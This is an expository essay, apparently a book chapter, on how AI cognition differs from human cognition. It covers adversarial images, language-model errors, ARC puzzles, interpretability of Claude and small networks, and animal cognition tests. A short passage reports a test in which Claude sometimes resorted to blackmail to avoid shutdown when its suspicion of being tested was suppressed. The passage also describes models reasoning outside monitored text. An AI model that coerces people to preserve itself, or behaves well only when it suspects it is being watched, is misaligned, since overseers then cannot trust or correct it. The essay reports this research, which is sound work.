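To make such a picture, a researcher calculates whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the network's score for the wrong label, then changes every pixel slightly in that direction. A simplified classifier might add up evidence from 10,000 pixels, with a one-unit change in any pixel shifting the total by one. Changing every pixel by 0.01 in the harmful direction would then shift the total by 100. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and shift it by only about 1.

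*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that the alterations causing such errors change real features that people don't see. This contradicted critics who took the errors as proof that classifiers had learned nothing about the objects.

Their definitions are simplest with two labels, +1 and −1. A feature f is a number computed from a picture x, and y is the picture's correct label. The feature is *useful* if y × f(x) is positive on average, so the feature tends to point to the right label. It is *robust* if this average stays positive even when an opponent makes the most damaging small change to each picture. The shape of an animal's ears might be a robust feature. A useful feature that fails the second condition is *non-robust*. A faint regularity in the pixels of the fur might be an example.

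To test whether classifiers use non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looked like nonsense:

1. They took a photograph, say of a dog, and picked a label at random, say "cat".
2. They altered the photograph imperceptibly until a trained network called it a cat.
3. They filed it under "cat" and did the same with the rest of the set, so that to a person most of the labels looked wrong.
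4. They trained a new network from scratch on these pictures alone.
5. They tested the new network on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

On CIFAR-10, a standard image collection with ten categories, the new network was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a normally trained network. It had learned to recognise real cats from pictures in which a person could find almost nothing cat-like.

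A small amount of visible information may have leaked into this training set, so a second version is more convincing. Its false labels followed a fixed rule; for example, every dog might be labelled "cat". A network that went by what people see would learn to call dogs cats, and so get ordinary photographs wrong. The network trained on this version still got 43.7% of them right, so it must have relied heavily on features people can't see.

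Ilyas and colleagues also did the reverse, building a set of pictures that kept mostly the robust features. A network trained on these in the ordinary way was much harder to fool. But as *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper on the dispute, points out, it was also less accurate on natural photographs, because the invisible features are useful for classifying them.

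This reading also explains why a picture that fools one network often fools another, separately trained network. Both have learned the same faint patterns from similar photographs.

Some adversarial pictures don't exploit real patterns in the data. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that another researcher, Preetum Nakkiran, had constructed pictures of this kind, and that a new network trained on them learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and treats them as blind spots of one trained network. An investigator therefore has to find out whether a given picture exploits a real pattern in the data or a fault in the network.

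Using a real pattern does not amount to understanding. A cashier might spot forged banknotes by a quirk in their serial numbers without knowing anything about printing. But the experiments do refute the inference that a pattern doesn't exist because people can't see it. Such patterns are among the better candidates for the distinctions without a human counterpart that Pierucci and colleagues described.

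### Whether people can see what the machine saw

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, questioned whether people find such pictures meaningless. In their first experiment, they used 48 abstract patterns that a classifier had labelled as familiar objects. They told 200 people to "think like a machine" and choose between the classifier's label and a label taken at random from another picture. People chose the classifier's label 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

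People might prefer "bagel" to "pinwheel" for an orange-yellow blob just because of its colour, so Zhou and Firestone ran a second experiment in which the alternative was the classifier's own second choice, such as "pretzel" for the bagel picture. People still favoured the classifier's first choice more often than chance for 71% of the pictures. When other participants saw all 48 labels at once, the classifier's label was among their five most popular answers for 63% of the pictures, against about 10% by chance. The results were similar when Zhou and Firestone asked "What is this?" without mentioning the machine.

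Later experiments weakened the case. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that agreement with the machine's labels varied greatly from person to person and picture to picture, and seemed to come from educated guesses based on features such as colour. Agreement fell nearly to chance when experiments controlled for the choice of pictures and alternative labels. People seldom picked the machine's label if the other options also matched the picture superficially.

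These controls matter more than the size of the original effect, because Zhou and Firestone asked whether people and machines see alike. People can also predict a mistake without sharing it. For example, parents who recognize a cow can often tell that a toddler will call it a dog.

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested whether the kind of alteration that makes a network mistake an elephant for a clock also influences people, in ways they might not notice. They showed people pairs of altered photographs and asked which one looked more like, for example, a cat, even if neither showed one. The alterations pushed people's choices in the same direction as the machine's errors.

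The effect was slight, and nobody mistook an elephant for a clock. Still, it suggests that human vision responds weakly to some of the patterns that dominate a network's decision. If so, human vision and the network differ in how much weight they give to patterns as well as in which patterns they can detect.

### Language models and improbable answers

Language models make different mistakes from image classifiers, and McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, predicted some of them from how engineers train the models. They borrowed their approach from biology, where an animal's abilities can reflect the problems it has to solve. Clark's nutcracker, for example, buries thousands of seeds a year and has a better memory for places than a related jay that depends less on buried food. The problem a language model has to solve is predicting the next word, or autoregression,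 so McCoy and colleagues expected models to do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even in tasks where likelihood should make no difference.

One such task is decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "cat" becomes "png". To decode a message, one moves each letter back by the same number of places, whether or not the message makes sense. Yet GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model in 2023, correctly decoded 51% of messages that were likely sentences and only 13% of those that were unlikely ones.

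GPT-4 also did better on more familiar versions of a task. Ciphers that shift each letter by 13 places are over a hundred times more common on the internet than those that shift by 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the shift was 13. When the shift was 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet", which is fluent but has little connection to the encoded letters. In other examples, it counted 30 letters correctly but also answered 30 when there were 29, a number that appears less often in text. It multiplied three-digit numbers correctly 46% of the time when they were written in digits and 17% of the time when they were written as words with alternating capitals.

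McCoy and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to rate the difficulty of fifteen questions that it had just answered wrongly. It rated every one a 1 on a scale from 1 to 10. Most people who failed to decode a message would at least know that it was hard.

These errors look alien, but McCoy and colleagues did not test people on the same items, so they could not measure the difference. They point out that people also repair unlikely sentences. In an earlier experiment, many people who read "The mother gave the candle the daughter" took it to mean that the daughter received the candle. McCoy and colleagues guessed, plausibly, that likelihood would have a much weaker effect on people following a fixed procedure such as decoding.

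A year later they tested o1, a model that OpenAI had trained to reason through problems before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports much better results on rare tasks. For example, o1 formed acronyms from the second letters of a list of words correctly 99.9% of the time, compared with 100% for the usual first letters. But its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely.

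OpenAI hid the text o1 wrote while reasoning but disclosed its length. This gave McCoy and colleagues a second measure of difficulty, much as psychologists use people's response times. The model wrote far more before forming an acronym from the second letters of words than from the first letters, although it almost never got either wrong. The rare task was still harder for it, but the extra reasoning kept its accuracy high.

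McCoy and colleagues suggested that running program code could remove the problem, since code does not favour likely answers. A model that writes and runs a short decoding program would avoid the errors, but its behaviour in other tasks would stay the same. A high score from a current model with such tools would therefore not show that likelihood no longer influenced its answers.

### Right answers for unintended reasons

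A test that scores only the answers can miss a machine that is right for the wrong reason. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles. Mitchell, who calls AI an alien intelligence, was one of the researchers. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules use simple ideas, such as inside and outside or same and different, and the designers meant them to be easy for people.

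Machines once did badly on grid puzzles that test abstract reasoning. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) cites overall scores of 91% for people and 25% for GPT-4. By 2025, OpenAI's o3 solved 77.1% when it received the grids as rows of numbers, with each number representing a colour. People scored 73% in Beger and colleagues' comparison, which counted only first attempts.

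Beger and colleagues also asked the models to state the rule in words, and compared it with the rule the designers intended. In one puzzle, the solver has to return the middle colour of a row, with each colour represented by a number. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 proposed finding the numbers that occur least often, sorting them and taking the second smallest. This gave the right answer, but only because of how the colours happened to be numbered. A person who found the middle colour by sorting the colours' names alphabetically would be relying on a similar coincidence.

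With text grids and access to programming tools, o3 solved 75.6% of the puzzles. About 27% of its correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. Objects and shapes appeared more often in people's rules, and cells, rows and numbers appeared more often in the models' rules.

When the puzzles were shown as pictures instead of numbers, o3 with tools produced the right grid for only 29.2% of them but stated the intended rule for 40%. It often had the right idea but could not carry it out, partly because the models had trouble working out the size of a grid from an image. Counting only correct grids would therefore underrate o3's grasp of the ideas when it worked from pictures, though it would overrate it when o3 worked from numbers.

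One weakness of the comparison with people is that Beger and colleagues could not classify the human rule for roughly 19% of the correct human answers, because the rule was missing or unclear. If all of those answers had relied on unintended rules, the human figure would rise from 7% to about 26%, almost the same as o3's. This is very unlikely, but the true gap could be a good deal smaller than it looks.

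The second is that people saw coloured pictures while the models received numbers. People given only the numbers might also notice patterns in them, and Beger and colleagues accept that nobody had tested this. They mainly disputed the claim that a high score on the number version proves human-like abstraction, and their results do count against it.

The stated rules were reasonable evidence, although a model could also have made up a rule after finding its answer. In over 90% of the cases Beger and colleagues checked, the model's grid matched its stated rule. But the kind of rule often changed between attempts. When each model tried 48 of the puzzles three times, its rule fell into the same class all three times in only a little over half of the cases.

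o3 is an old model by now. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, tested newer ones on 1,600 fresh puzzles of the same kind, which the models could not have seen in training. Each puzzle had ten test grids instead of the original three, so a model that had found a rule that worked only by luck was likely to be caught out. The highest average score was 63.5%, from Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B. But even the best model got all ten grids right in fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

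If a model either applied the right rule to every grid in a puzzle or failed on all of them, a score of 63.5% on single grids would mean that it solved about 63.5% of the puzzles perfectly. If it had the same independent chance of success on every grid, it would solve about 1% of them perfectly (0.635¹⁰). The models' actual results fall between these two. They seem to use a method that works on many of the grids in a puzzle, but either it is not quite the right rule or they apply it unreliably.

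Mondorf and colleagues tested models that anyone can download, so that others could repeat the tests, and left out the strongest commercial systems. The top scores were lowest on puzzles about counting, order, and same and different, and highest on puzzles about finding the centre. The clearest remaining weakness of the strongest systems is in exact vision. In the 2026 benchmarks that included GPT-6 Astra, gaps were still larger on tasks that need precise geometry, which is also where o3 lost most of its marks on the picture version of ConceptARC.

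### A model trained to choose as people do

All these researchers were testing systems built to give good answers. In *Centaur* (2024, published in *Nature* in 2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues set out to build one that answers as people do, including their mistakes. They further trained an existing language model on Psych-101, a collection of data from 160 psychology experiments in which more than 60,000 people made over ten million choices. Given a description of an experiment and a participant's choices so far, Centaur predicts what the participant will do next.

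Binz and colleagues reported that their model, Centaur, predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than existing psychological models did. They reported that it also did well on experiments with a new cover story or a changed structure, and on some in entirely new areas. They presented it as a step towards a unified model of human cognition.

Matching errors are weaker evidence of a shared strategy when someone has trained the system to match them. Two pupils who make the same odd mistakes in an exam may have the same misunderstanding, or one may have copied from the other. Centaur learned from human answers, so the errors it shares with people are weaker evidence that it thinks as they do. Its success with unfamiliar experiments is stronger evidence than its success with new participants in familiar ones, because in the unfamiliar experiments it had no human answers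 to the same questions to learn from.

Critics object to inferring human-like cognition from human-like behaviour. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur leads towards a model of behaviour without cognition, because it includes no proposed mechanism for how people make choices. The paper adds that such a system could probably model any data with enough statistical regularity, whether or not people had produced it. If so, Centaur's fit to human data is not evidence that it is especially similar to human minds.

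*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) similarly objects that researchers who compare only outputs will count a system with cognition and one without it as equals. It also says that Centaur's supporters assume functionalism, Putnam's view that a mental state's role is what matters, without defending it.

Functionalism may not help the supporters even if it is true. Most functionalists count a state's relations to other states inside the system as part of its role, and Centaur's predictions don't show what those relations are. A system could predict people's choices very well and still easily store a list of two hundred digits, which human short-term memory can't do. The critics are therefore right about the limits of what good predictions can prove. Whether or not Centaur thinks, it could still be useful to psychologists, for example to try out an experiment before they recruit anyone.

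### From errors to mechanisms

Geirhos and colleagues treat shared errors as necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy. They give the example of two programs for sorting a list. Quicksort divides the list around a chosen item, while Mergesort sorts smaller parts and combines them. Both always produce the same sorted list, so comparing their outputs could not tell them apart.

Even the claim of necessity holds only if the errors are systematic. Two pupils may both use long multiplication and both get 80 sums out of 100 right, but if each fails only through random slips, their κ will be close to 0. Such noise may be one reason people's κ with one another was only 0.331. A machine's score should therefore be compared with 0.331, not with 1.

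Differences in test conditions may also explain some of the mismatch between human and AI errors. People saw each of Geirhos and colleagues' pictures for a fifth of a second, and o3 received numbers where people saw colours.

Within these limits, errors can still rule out methods. A program that decoded a cipher by shifting each letter back separately would do equally well with likely and unlikely messages, so GPT-4 cannot have been doing only this. At least two other methods fit the results. The model might decode every letter correctly and then replace an odd word with a likelier one, or it might decode a few letters and guess the rest. Either method could change "of their owl" to "of their own" in a message about building a bridge.

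Random strings of letters would help to show whether a model decodes everything first or guesses, because no similar string is likelier. The model should do well on them if it decodes first and fail if it guesses. But it might use one method for short messages and the other for long ones, or do something that no experimenter has thought of. A researcher has to examine the activity inside the network to find out whether the letters of "owl" were ever present before "own" appeared.

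## What the inner workings of AI systems show

Developers can record every number a neural network computes, so its activity is open to inspection in a way that a person's thoughts are not. But the numbers aren't labeled with what they represent. A language model processes text in a series of stages called layers, and at each layer it holds a long list of numbers for every word or piece of a word. Researchers have to find patterns in these lists that correspond to something identifiable, then check that the model uses those patterns.

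### Finding a pattern and changing it

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. In one of their simplest cases, Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

1. They trained a second network to imitate the model, using 30 million "features" in place of its neurons. A neuron often does several unrelated jobs, while a feature often responds to one recognisable thing.
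2. They labelled features by looking at the texts that activated them. Some responded to Texas, for example.
3. They traced which features raised or lowered the activity of others. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin".
4. They went back to the original model, suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, which they had found with a similar sentence about Oakland. Claude then answered "Sacramento".

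The last step, the swap, matters most because it shows that Claude's answer depended on the Texas pattern. A pattern inside a model could track something without affecting the answer, just as a speedometer's needle tracks a car's speed without controlling it.

The method often fails. Lindsey and colleagues say it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they call their published cases "a biased sample".

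### Adding on a circle

Researchers can explain a very small network much more fully. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a single-layer network whose only task was to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. This works like a clock with 113 hours. For 80 + 50, the total is 130, so the answer is 17.

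A person would add the numbers and subtract 113 if necessary. The network instead turned each number into an angle:

1. It represented a number *a* by the cosine and sine of the angle *wa*, where *w* is 360° × *k*/113 and *k* is a whole number called the frequency. With *k* = 14, and leaving out complete turns, 80 becomes 328.1° and 50 becomes 70.1°.
2. It combined the two angles with a formula from school trigonometry, cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B. Here that gives (0.849 × 0.341) − (−0.528 × 0.940), or about 0.786. This is the cosine of 38.2°, which is the angle for 17. A similar formula gives the sine.
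3. It scored every possible answer *c* by cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is exactly 1 when *c* is right.
4. It did this for five frequencies and added up the scores.

The table shows why one frequency is not enough. It gives all five the same weight, which simplifies what the network does.

| Possible answer | *k* = 14 | *k* = 35 | *k* = 41 | *k* = 42 | *k* = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
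| 17 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 18 | 0.712 | −0.367 | −0.651 | −0.692 | −0.969 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |

At the first frequency, 25 looks almost as good as 17, but the others expose it.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by altering the network's output. Removing any of the five frequencies made the network's answers much less reliable, while keeping only those five cut its error by 70%. Of the 512 units in its main processing stage, 433 responded mostly to a single frequency.

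Engineers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and at first it memorised them. The circular method developed over thousands of further rounds of training, and the network did not become good at pairs it had never seen until near the end. Its answers on the training pairs stayed right throughout, so testing it on those pairs alone would not have revealed the change of method.

Pupils don't add with cosines, but every step of this method uses mathematics that people invented. Networks can also do the same task by different methods. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites evidence that different training settings produce different mechanisms for the same sums, although the paper's aim is to find one abstract algorithm behind them. Whether two networks use the same method depends on how much detail the description includes,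 as with the ways of multiplying 17 by 24.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude adds two-digit numbers along parallel paths. When it added 36 and 59, one path estimated the total, with features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 leading to a feature for a total near 92. Another path worked out only the last digit, which is exactly 5 because 6 plus 9 is 15. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so together the paths give the right answer.

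When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. But when they examined how it had produced 95, they found the same parallel paths as before. They propose that Claude learned to describe addition by imitating descriptions in its training text, and learned to do addition by a separate process, without learning what method it was using.

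People also give false accounts of their own methods. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often explain their behaviour with a plausible theory about it rather than by observing their own minds. Like Claude, people memorise the sums of one-digit numbers and make rough estimates, but Claude's way of doing both at once and never carrying looks odd.

Claude also uses these features where no person would think to add. One citation in the test material was to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so adding 1959 to the volume number gives the year, 1995. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was active just before the date. When the researchers replaced it with a feature for adding 9 and 9, Claude predicted 1998.

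Other language models seem to add on circles, as the small network did. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports this for three mid-sized models. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, by Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, describes the same thing in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. To find the month six months after August, Llama converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. It stores each number as positions on several circles, which give the remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. For 6 + 8, the first three remainders are 0, 4 and 4. These fit 14 but also 4 and 24, so the model also needs the remainder after division by 100.

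Goodfire says this "probably seems like an alien solution" but notes that mathematicians have long used the technique. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* compares it to decimal digits. The comparison is apt because the last digit of a number goes back to 0 after 9, so anyone who works with last digits is already using a circle of ten. When Goodfire changed the sum held on Llama's circles, the month the model predicted changed to match. But Goodfire had to enlarge the patterns to many times their natural size, and it calls its account incomplete.

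Elsewhere in Claude, the steps look more like those a person would report. When Claude was asked to continue a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", its features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began the second line. Lindsey and colleagues then inserted a different final word into 25 other poems, and Claude ended the line with the inserted word 70% of the time. They found this planning in only about half the poems they studied.

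Lindsey and colleagues also gave Claude the case of a pregnant woman with pain in her upper right abdomen, a headache and nausea. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, became active alongside features for bile duct disorders, and the preeclampsia features led Claude to suggest asking about disturbed vision. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) compares this with a doctor's differential diagnosis, which weighs rival explanations of the same symptoms. The comparison is reasonable, but this was a textbook case, and Claude may follow the steps because textbooks set them out.

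### Whether different models converge

Researchers can learn little about a model's whole stock of concepts from case studies of single sums and sentences. A broader approach is to compare how different systems arrange the same things. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as models become more capable, their internal representations approach a shared statistical model of reality. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's idea of a single reality behind appearances.

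Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, repeated the original test with 1,024 pictures and their captions. A vision model processed the pictures and a language model processed the captions. For each picture, the researchers listed the ten other pictures that the vision model represented most similarly, and for its caption, the ten other captions that the language model represented most similarly. If three of the listed captions belong to listed pictures, the score is 0.3. The average score expected by chance is 10/1,023, or about 0.01.

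Other measures compare the whole arrangement of items instead of each item's closest neighbours. Gröger and colleagues showed that large models can score well on these measures by chance. A larger model usually describes each item with more numbers, which raises the similarity expected by chance. It also has more layers, and researchers usually report the best match between any two layers. Two models with 12 layers each allow 144 comparisons, and two with 24 layers each allow 576, so the best match between the larger models is likely to be higher even if every match is due to chance.

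To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, and recalculated the best match many times. They set a threshold τ that shuffled data would exceed only 5% of the time, and converted each real score *s* into

(*s* − τ) / (1 − τ)

with anything below the threshold counting as 0. If the raw score is 0.30 and the threshold is 0.20, the corrected score is only 0.125.

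Across 204 pairs of models, the correction removed much of the apparent convergence. It reduced the correlation between one common measure of the whole arrangement and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For the overlap between closest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models are becoming more alike in which things they place near one another, but not in how far apart they place them. Similarly, the London Underground map shows correctly which stations are next to each other, but not the distances between them. The researchers call their conclusion the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, because Aristotle, Plato's student, wrote about relations between things.

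A correlation of 0.85 means that more capable models agree more, not that they share 85% of their neighbours. The highest overlap Huh and colleagues reported between vision and language models was about 0.16, or fewer than two neighbours in ten, and they left open whether to call that strong. It is far above chance, but most neighbours still differ.

Researchers have since debated what exactly converges. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that the contrast between close neighbours and overall arrangement mixes two questions: whether models agree on relations or on distances, and whether they agree locally or everywhere. It tests these separately. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the original hypothesis claimed the strictest kind of agreement, but that the evidence for it came from one of the weakest kinds.

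Minsky would have expected some convergence, since he thought any efficient thinker would find many of the same ideas. But these models learned from pictures and text that people produced, which could make them converge even if he was wrong. As Pierucci and colleagues point out, two models could also converge on a distinction that no human makes.

### Comparing models with people

Some studies from 2025 compare models with people directly, using an odd-one-out task. Given an otter, a seal and a lamp, most people pick the lamp, which implies they find the otter and the seal most alike. Millions of such choices are enough to map how similar someone finds different objects.

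Changde Du and colleagues, in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, collected 4.7 million of these judgements about 1,854 everyday objects from language models, including one that also handles images. They summarised the choices with 66 dimensions, most of which people could interpret, such as whether something is an animal or food. The objects also fell into groups much like those in human judgements. This is good evidence that the models sort ordinary things in a broadly human way, though the data are choices, and a system could make human-like choices through a different process.

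In the same journal, Florian Mahner and colleagues applied the method to an image network. They found that the network relied much more on visual properties than people did, while people gave more weight to meaning. Two systems can therefore make many of the same judgements for partly different reasons, which a single similarity score would not reveal.

### Representations that a model can put into words

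People can describe only some of what happens in their minds. For example, they can say what they are planning for dinner but not how they keep their balance. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reports a similar division in Claude.

Their tool, the Jacobian lens, finds a pattern of activity for each word in the model's vocabulary. The researchers calculate how a tiny change in a layer's numbers would affect the model's chance of producing that word, at that point or later in the text, and average the result over a thousand prompts. The averaging picks out patterns that make a word available for the model to say in general, whether or not the model says it now. The researchers call this set of patterns the J-space.

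The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before Claude answered, the lens showed "soccer". When they replaced that pattern with the one for "rugby", Claude said "rugby". In a larger experiment, they split the model's pattern for each concept into the part inside the J-space and the rest. The J-space part accounted for only 6–7% of the pattern's variance, but swapping it brought the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest at the same strength.

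This is partly to be expected, because the lens looks for words a model might say. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also tested silent reasoning. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to think of a spider without mentioning it. The lens showed "spider", and when the researchers replaced it with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions of this kind, swaps produced the answer that fit the new word in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

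Some tasks did not depend on the J-space. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude then said the language was French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that when the researchers removed the most active J-space patterns, Claude still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts, but its success at reasoning in several steps fell almost to zero.

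Gurnee and colleagues compare this with global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. They claim that the two are similar in function, although the brain's workspace depends on signals that loop back, while the sharing they found in Claude happens in a single pass through its layers. Anthropic says that none of this shows whether Claude feels anything. *J-Space*, an independent walk-through that reproduces a small example on an open model, takes the same view.

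Anthropic was studying its own models, so outside scrutiny is valuable. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) mention in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that Anthropic's report was still changing during their discussions with one of the researchers, partly because of their questions.

The J-space may also help explain Claude's false account of its addition. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49, in the order a person would reach them. The model could put the result of each step into words, but not necessarily the process that produced it. Similarly, many adults know that 7 × 8 is 56 but can't say how they remember it.

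### What written reasoning leaves out

If a model can reason silently, its chain of thought may leave out something important. Anthropic describes a test in which Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Before the model had written anything, its J-space contained "fake" and "fictional". The model never resorted to blackmail in this scenario, but it sometimes did when researchers suppressed the patterns linked to suspicion of a test. Its good behaviour apparently depended in part on a suspicion that it did not have to express in its text.

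This matters to OpenAI, which monitors written reasoning for unwanted aims. Pachocki reported that its models are doing more without writing anything out, so monitoring will cover a smaller share of their reasoning. Written reasoning is most informative when a task is too long for the model to do without writing, because the model then has to use the text to reach its answer.

### Finding what the tools can find

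Most of the representations in these studies have familiar names, such as Texas, rabbit, Spanish and preeclampsia. Pierucci and colleagues argue that the methods make this likely. A probe, a small program that looks for a given property in a model's activity, needs examples that people have already labelled. Other methods start with a fixed list of human concepts. Even when a method doesn't start with particular concepts, researchers usually count it as successful only if people can label the results. These methods would therefore find mostly familiar concepts, whatever else the model represents.

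The studies of Claude have this problem too. The Jacobian lens assigns each pattern to a word in the vocabulary, so a concept with no word would be hard to detect this way. Lindsey and colleagues left out the prompts they could not interpret, and their imitation network missed part of the original model's activity. The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the activity in any layer. These gaps do not show that the remaining activity is strange. Much of it seems to handle things like grammar, which people also use without being able to explain how. The counting argument about indescribable properties does not show that it is strange either, because it does not identify which properties a model uses.

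The wrong tool can also make an ordinary method look strange. After Nanda and colleagues explained addition on a circle, other researchers studied networks that multiply and give the remainder. The activity seemed to be spread over every frequency, which suggested a method that was much harder to understand. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that these researchers had used a mathematical tool suited to addition. With the corresponding tool for multiplication, the activity was concentrated in a few clear frequencies, and the networks turned out to be adding logarithms.

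Remainders after division by 7 show how this works. The successive powers of 3, starting with 3⁰, leave remainders of 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, and then the pattern repeats. So 3⁴ leaves 4, and 3⁵ leaves 5. To multiply 4 by 5, one adds the exponents to get 9, then subtracts 6 because the pattern repeats every six steps. The result is 3, and 3³ is 27, which leaves a remainder of 6. Multiplying directly gives the same answer, since 4 × 5 is 20, which also leaves 6. The network, which had looked inscrutable, was multiplying much as people once did with tables of logarithms.

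### From move 37 to lessons for grandmasters

Board games let researchers start with the machine's ideas instead of human labels. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to some professional commentators. AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing there at about one in 10,000, yet it made the move and won the game. The move surprised people but was not beyond their understanding, and professionals later studied such moves and adopted some of the program's ideas.

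In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (*PNAS*, 2025), Lisa Schut and colleagues set out to find ideas of this kind and teach them. They used AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program that learned chess by playing itself and never saw a human game. They looked for patterns in its internal activity that separated the lines of play it chose from those it rejected. They kept a pattern only if another network could learn from examples of it and if it was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

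Four grandmasters then took part in three rounds. They first chose moves in positions where one of these patterns was strong, then studied similar positions along with AlphaZero's preferred moves, and finally chose moves in new positions. All four agreed with AlphaZero more often in the last round than in the first, though some improved much more than others.

The study had only four players and no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The players could also have learned a simpler rule that gave the same moves, rather than AlphaZero's own concept. Still, the study supports the view that some machine concepts are new to people but learnable. It cannot show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could never learn, because the researchers had already discarded those that another network failed to learn.

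## How to test for intelligence that is unlike ours

Schut and colleagues' filter would have excluded a chess concept that only AlphaZero could use, but a looser filter might have let in concepts that were not there. Anyone testing for an unfamiliar mind likewise risks missing one that is present or seeing one that is absent. Psychologists who study animals have made both mistakes, and some of their remedies also work for machines.

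### Clever Hans and the elephants' mirror

In the early 1900s Wilhelm von Osten, a retired Berlin schoolteacher, exhibited a horse called Clever Hans that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with his hoof. In 1904 a panel of experts looked for trickery and found none. Strangers got correct answers from Hans even when von Osten was absent.

The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions. Hans usually failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when he could not see the questioner. Pfungst noticed that people bent forward slightly to watch the hoof, then straightened up very slightly, without realizing it, when the taps reached the right number. Hans stopped tapping when he saw that movement. Pfungst later took the horse's part, tapping with his hand, and could often find the number a visitor was thinking of by watching for the same movement.

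The horse Clever Hans could read human posture better than the experts who examined him, but his admirers overlooked this ability and mistakenly believed he could add.

Tests on elephants show the second mistake more plainly. In the mirror test, which Gordon Gallup introduced in 1970, an experimenter marks an animal's body in a place it can see only in a mirror. If the animal uses the mirror to find and touch the mark, it apparently knows the reflection is its own. In 1989 Daniel Povinelli reported that two Asian elephants had failed the test, although they could use a mirror to find hidden food. But his mirror was much smaller than an elephant and stood outside the bars.

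In 2006 Joshua Plotnik, Frans de Waal and Diana Reiss put a mirror about 2.5 metres square inside an elephant enclosure at the Bronx Zoo. One of the three elephants there, Happy, repeatedly touched a white cross that the researchers had painted on her forehead. They had also put an invisible mark on the other side of her head to check that she wasn't responding to the feel or smell of the paint.

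The other two elephants did not touch their marks, which is hard to interpret. The philosophers Millière and Rathkopf (2024) observe in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* that an animal may fail this test merely because it does not want to remove the mark. This is plausible for elephants, which cover themselves in mud. The two experiments also differed in more than the size of the mirror, since the Bronx elephants could touch the mirror and look behind it.

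### Morgan's canon and the idealised human

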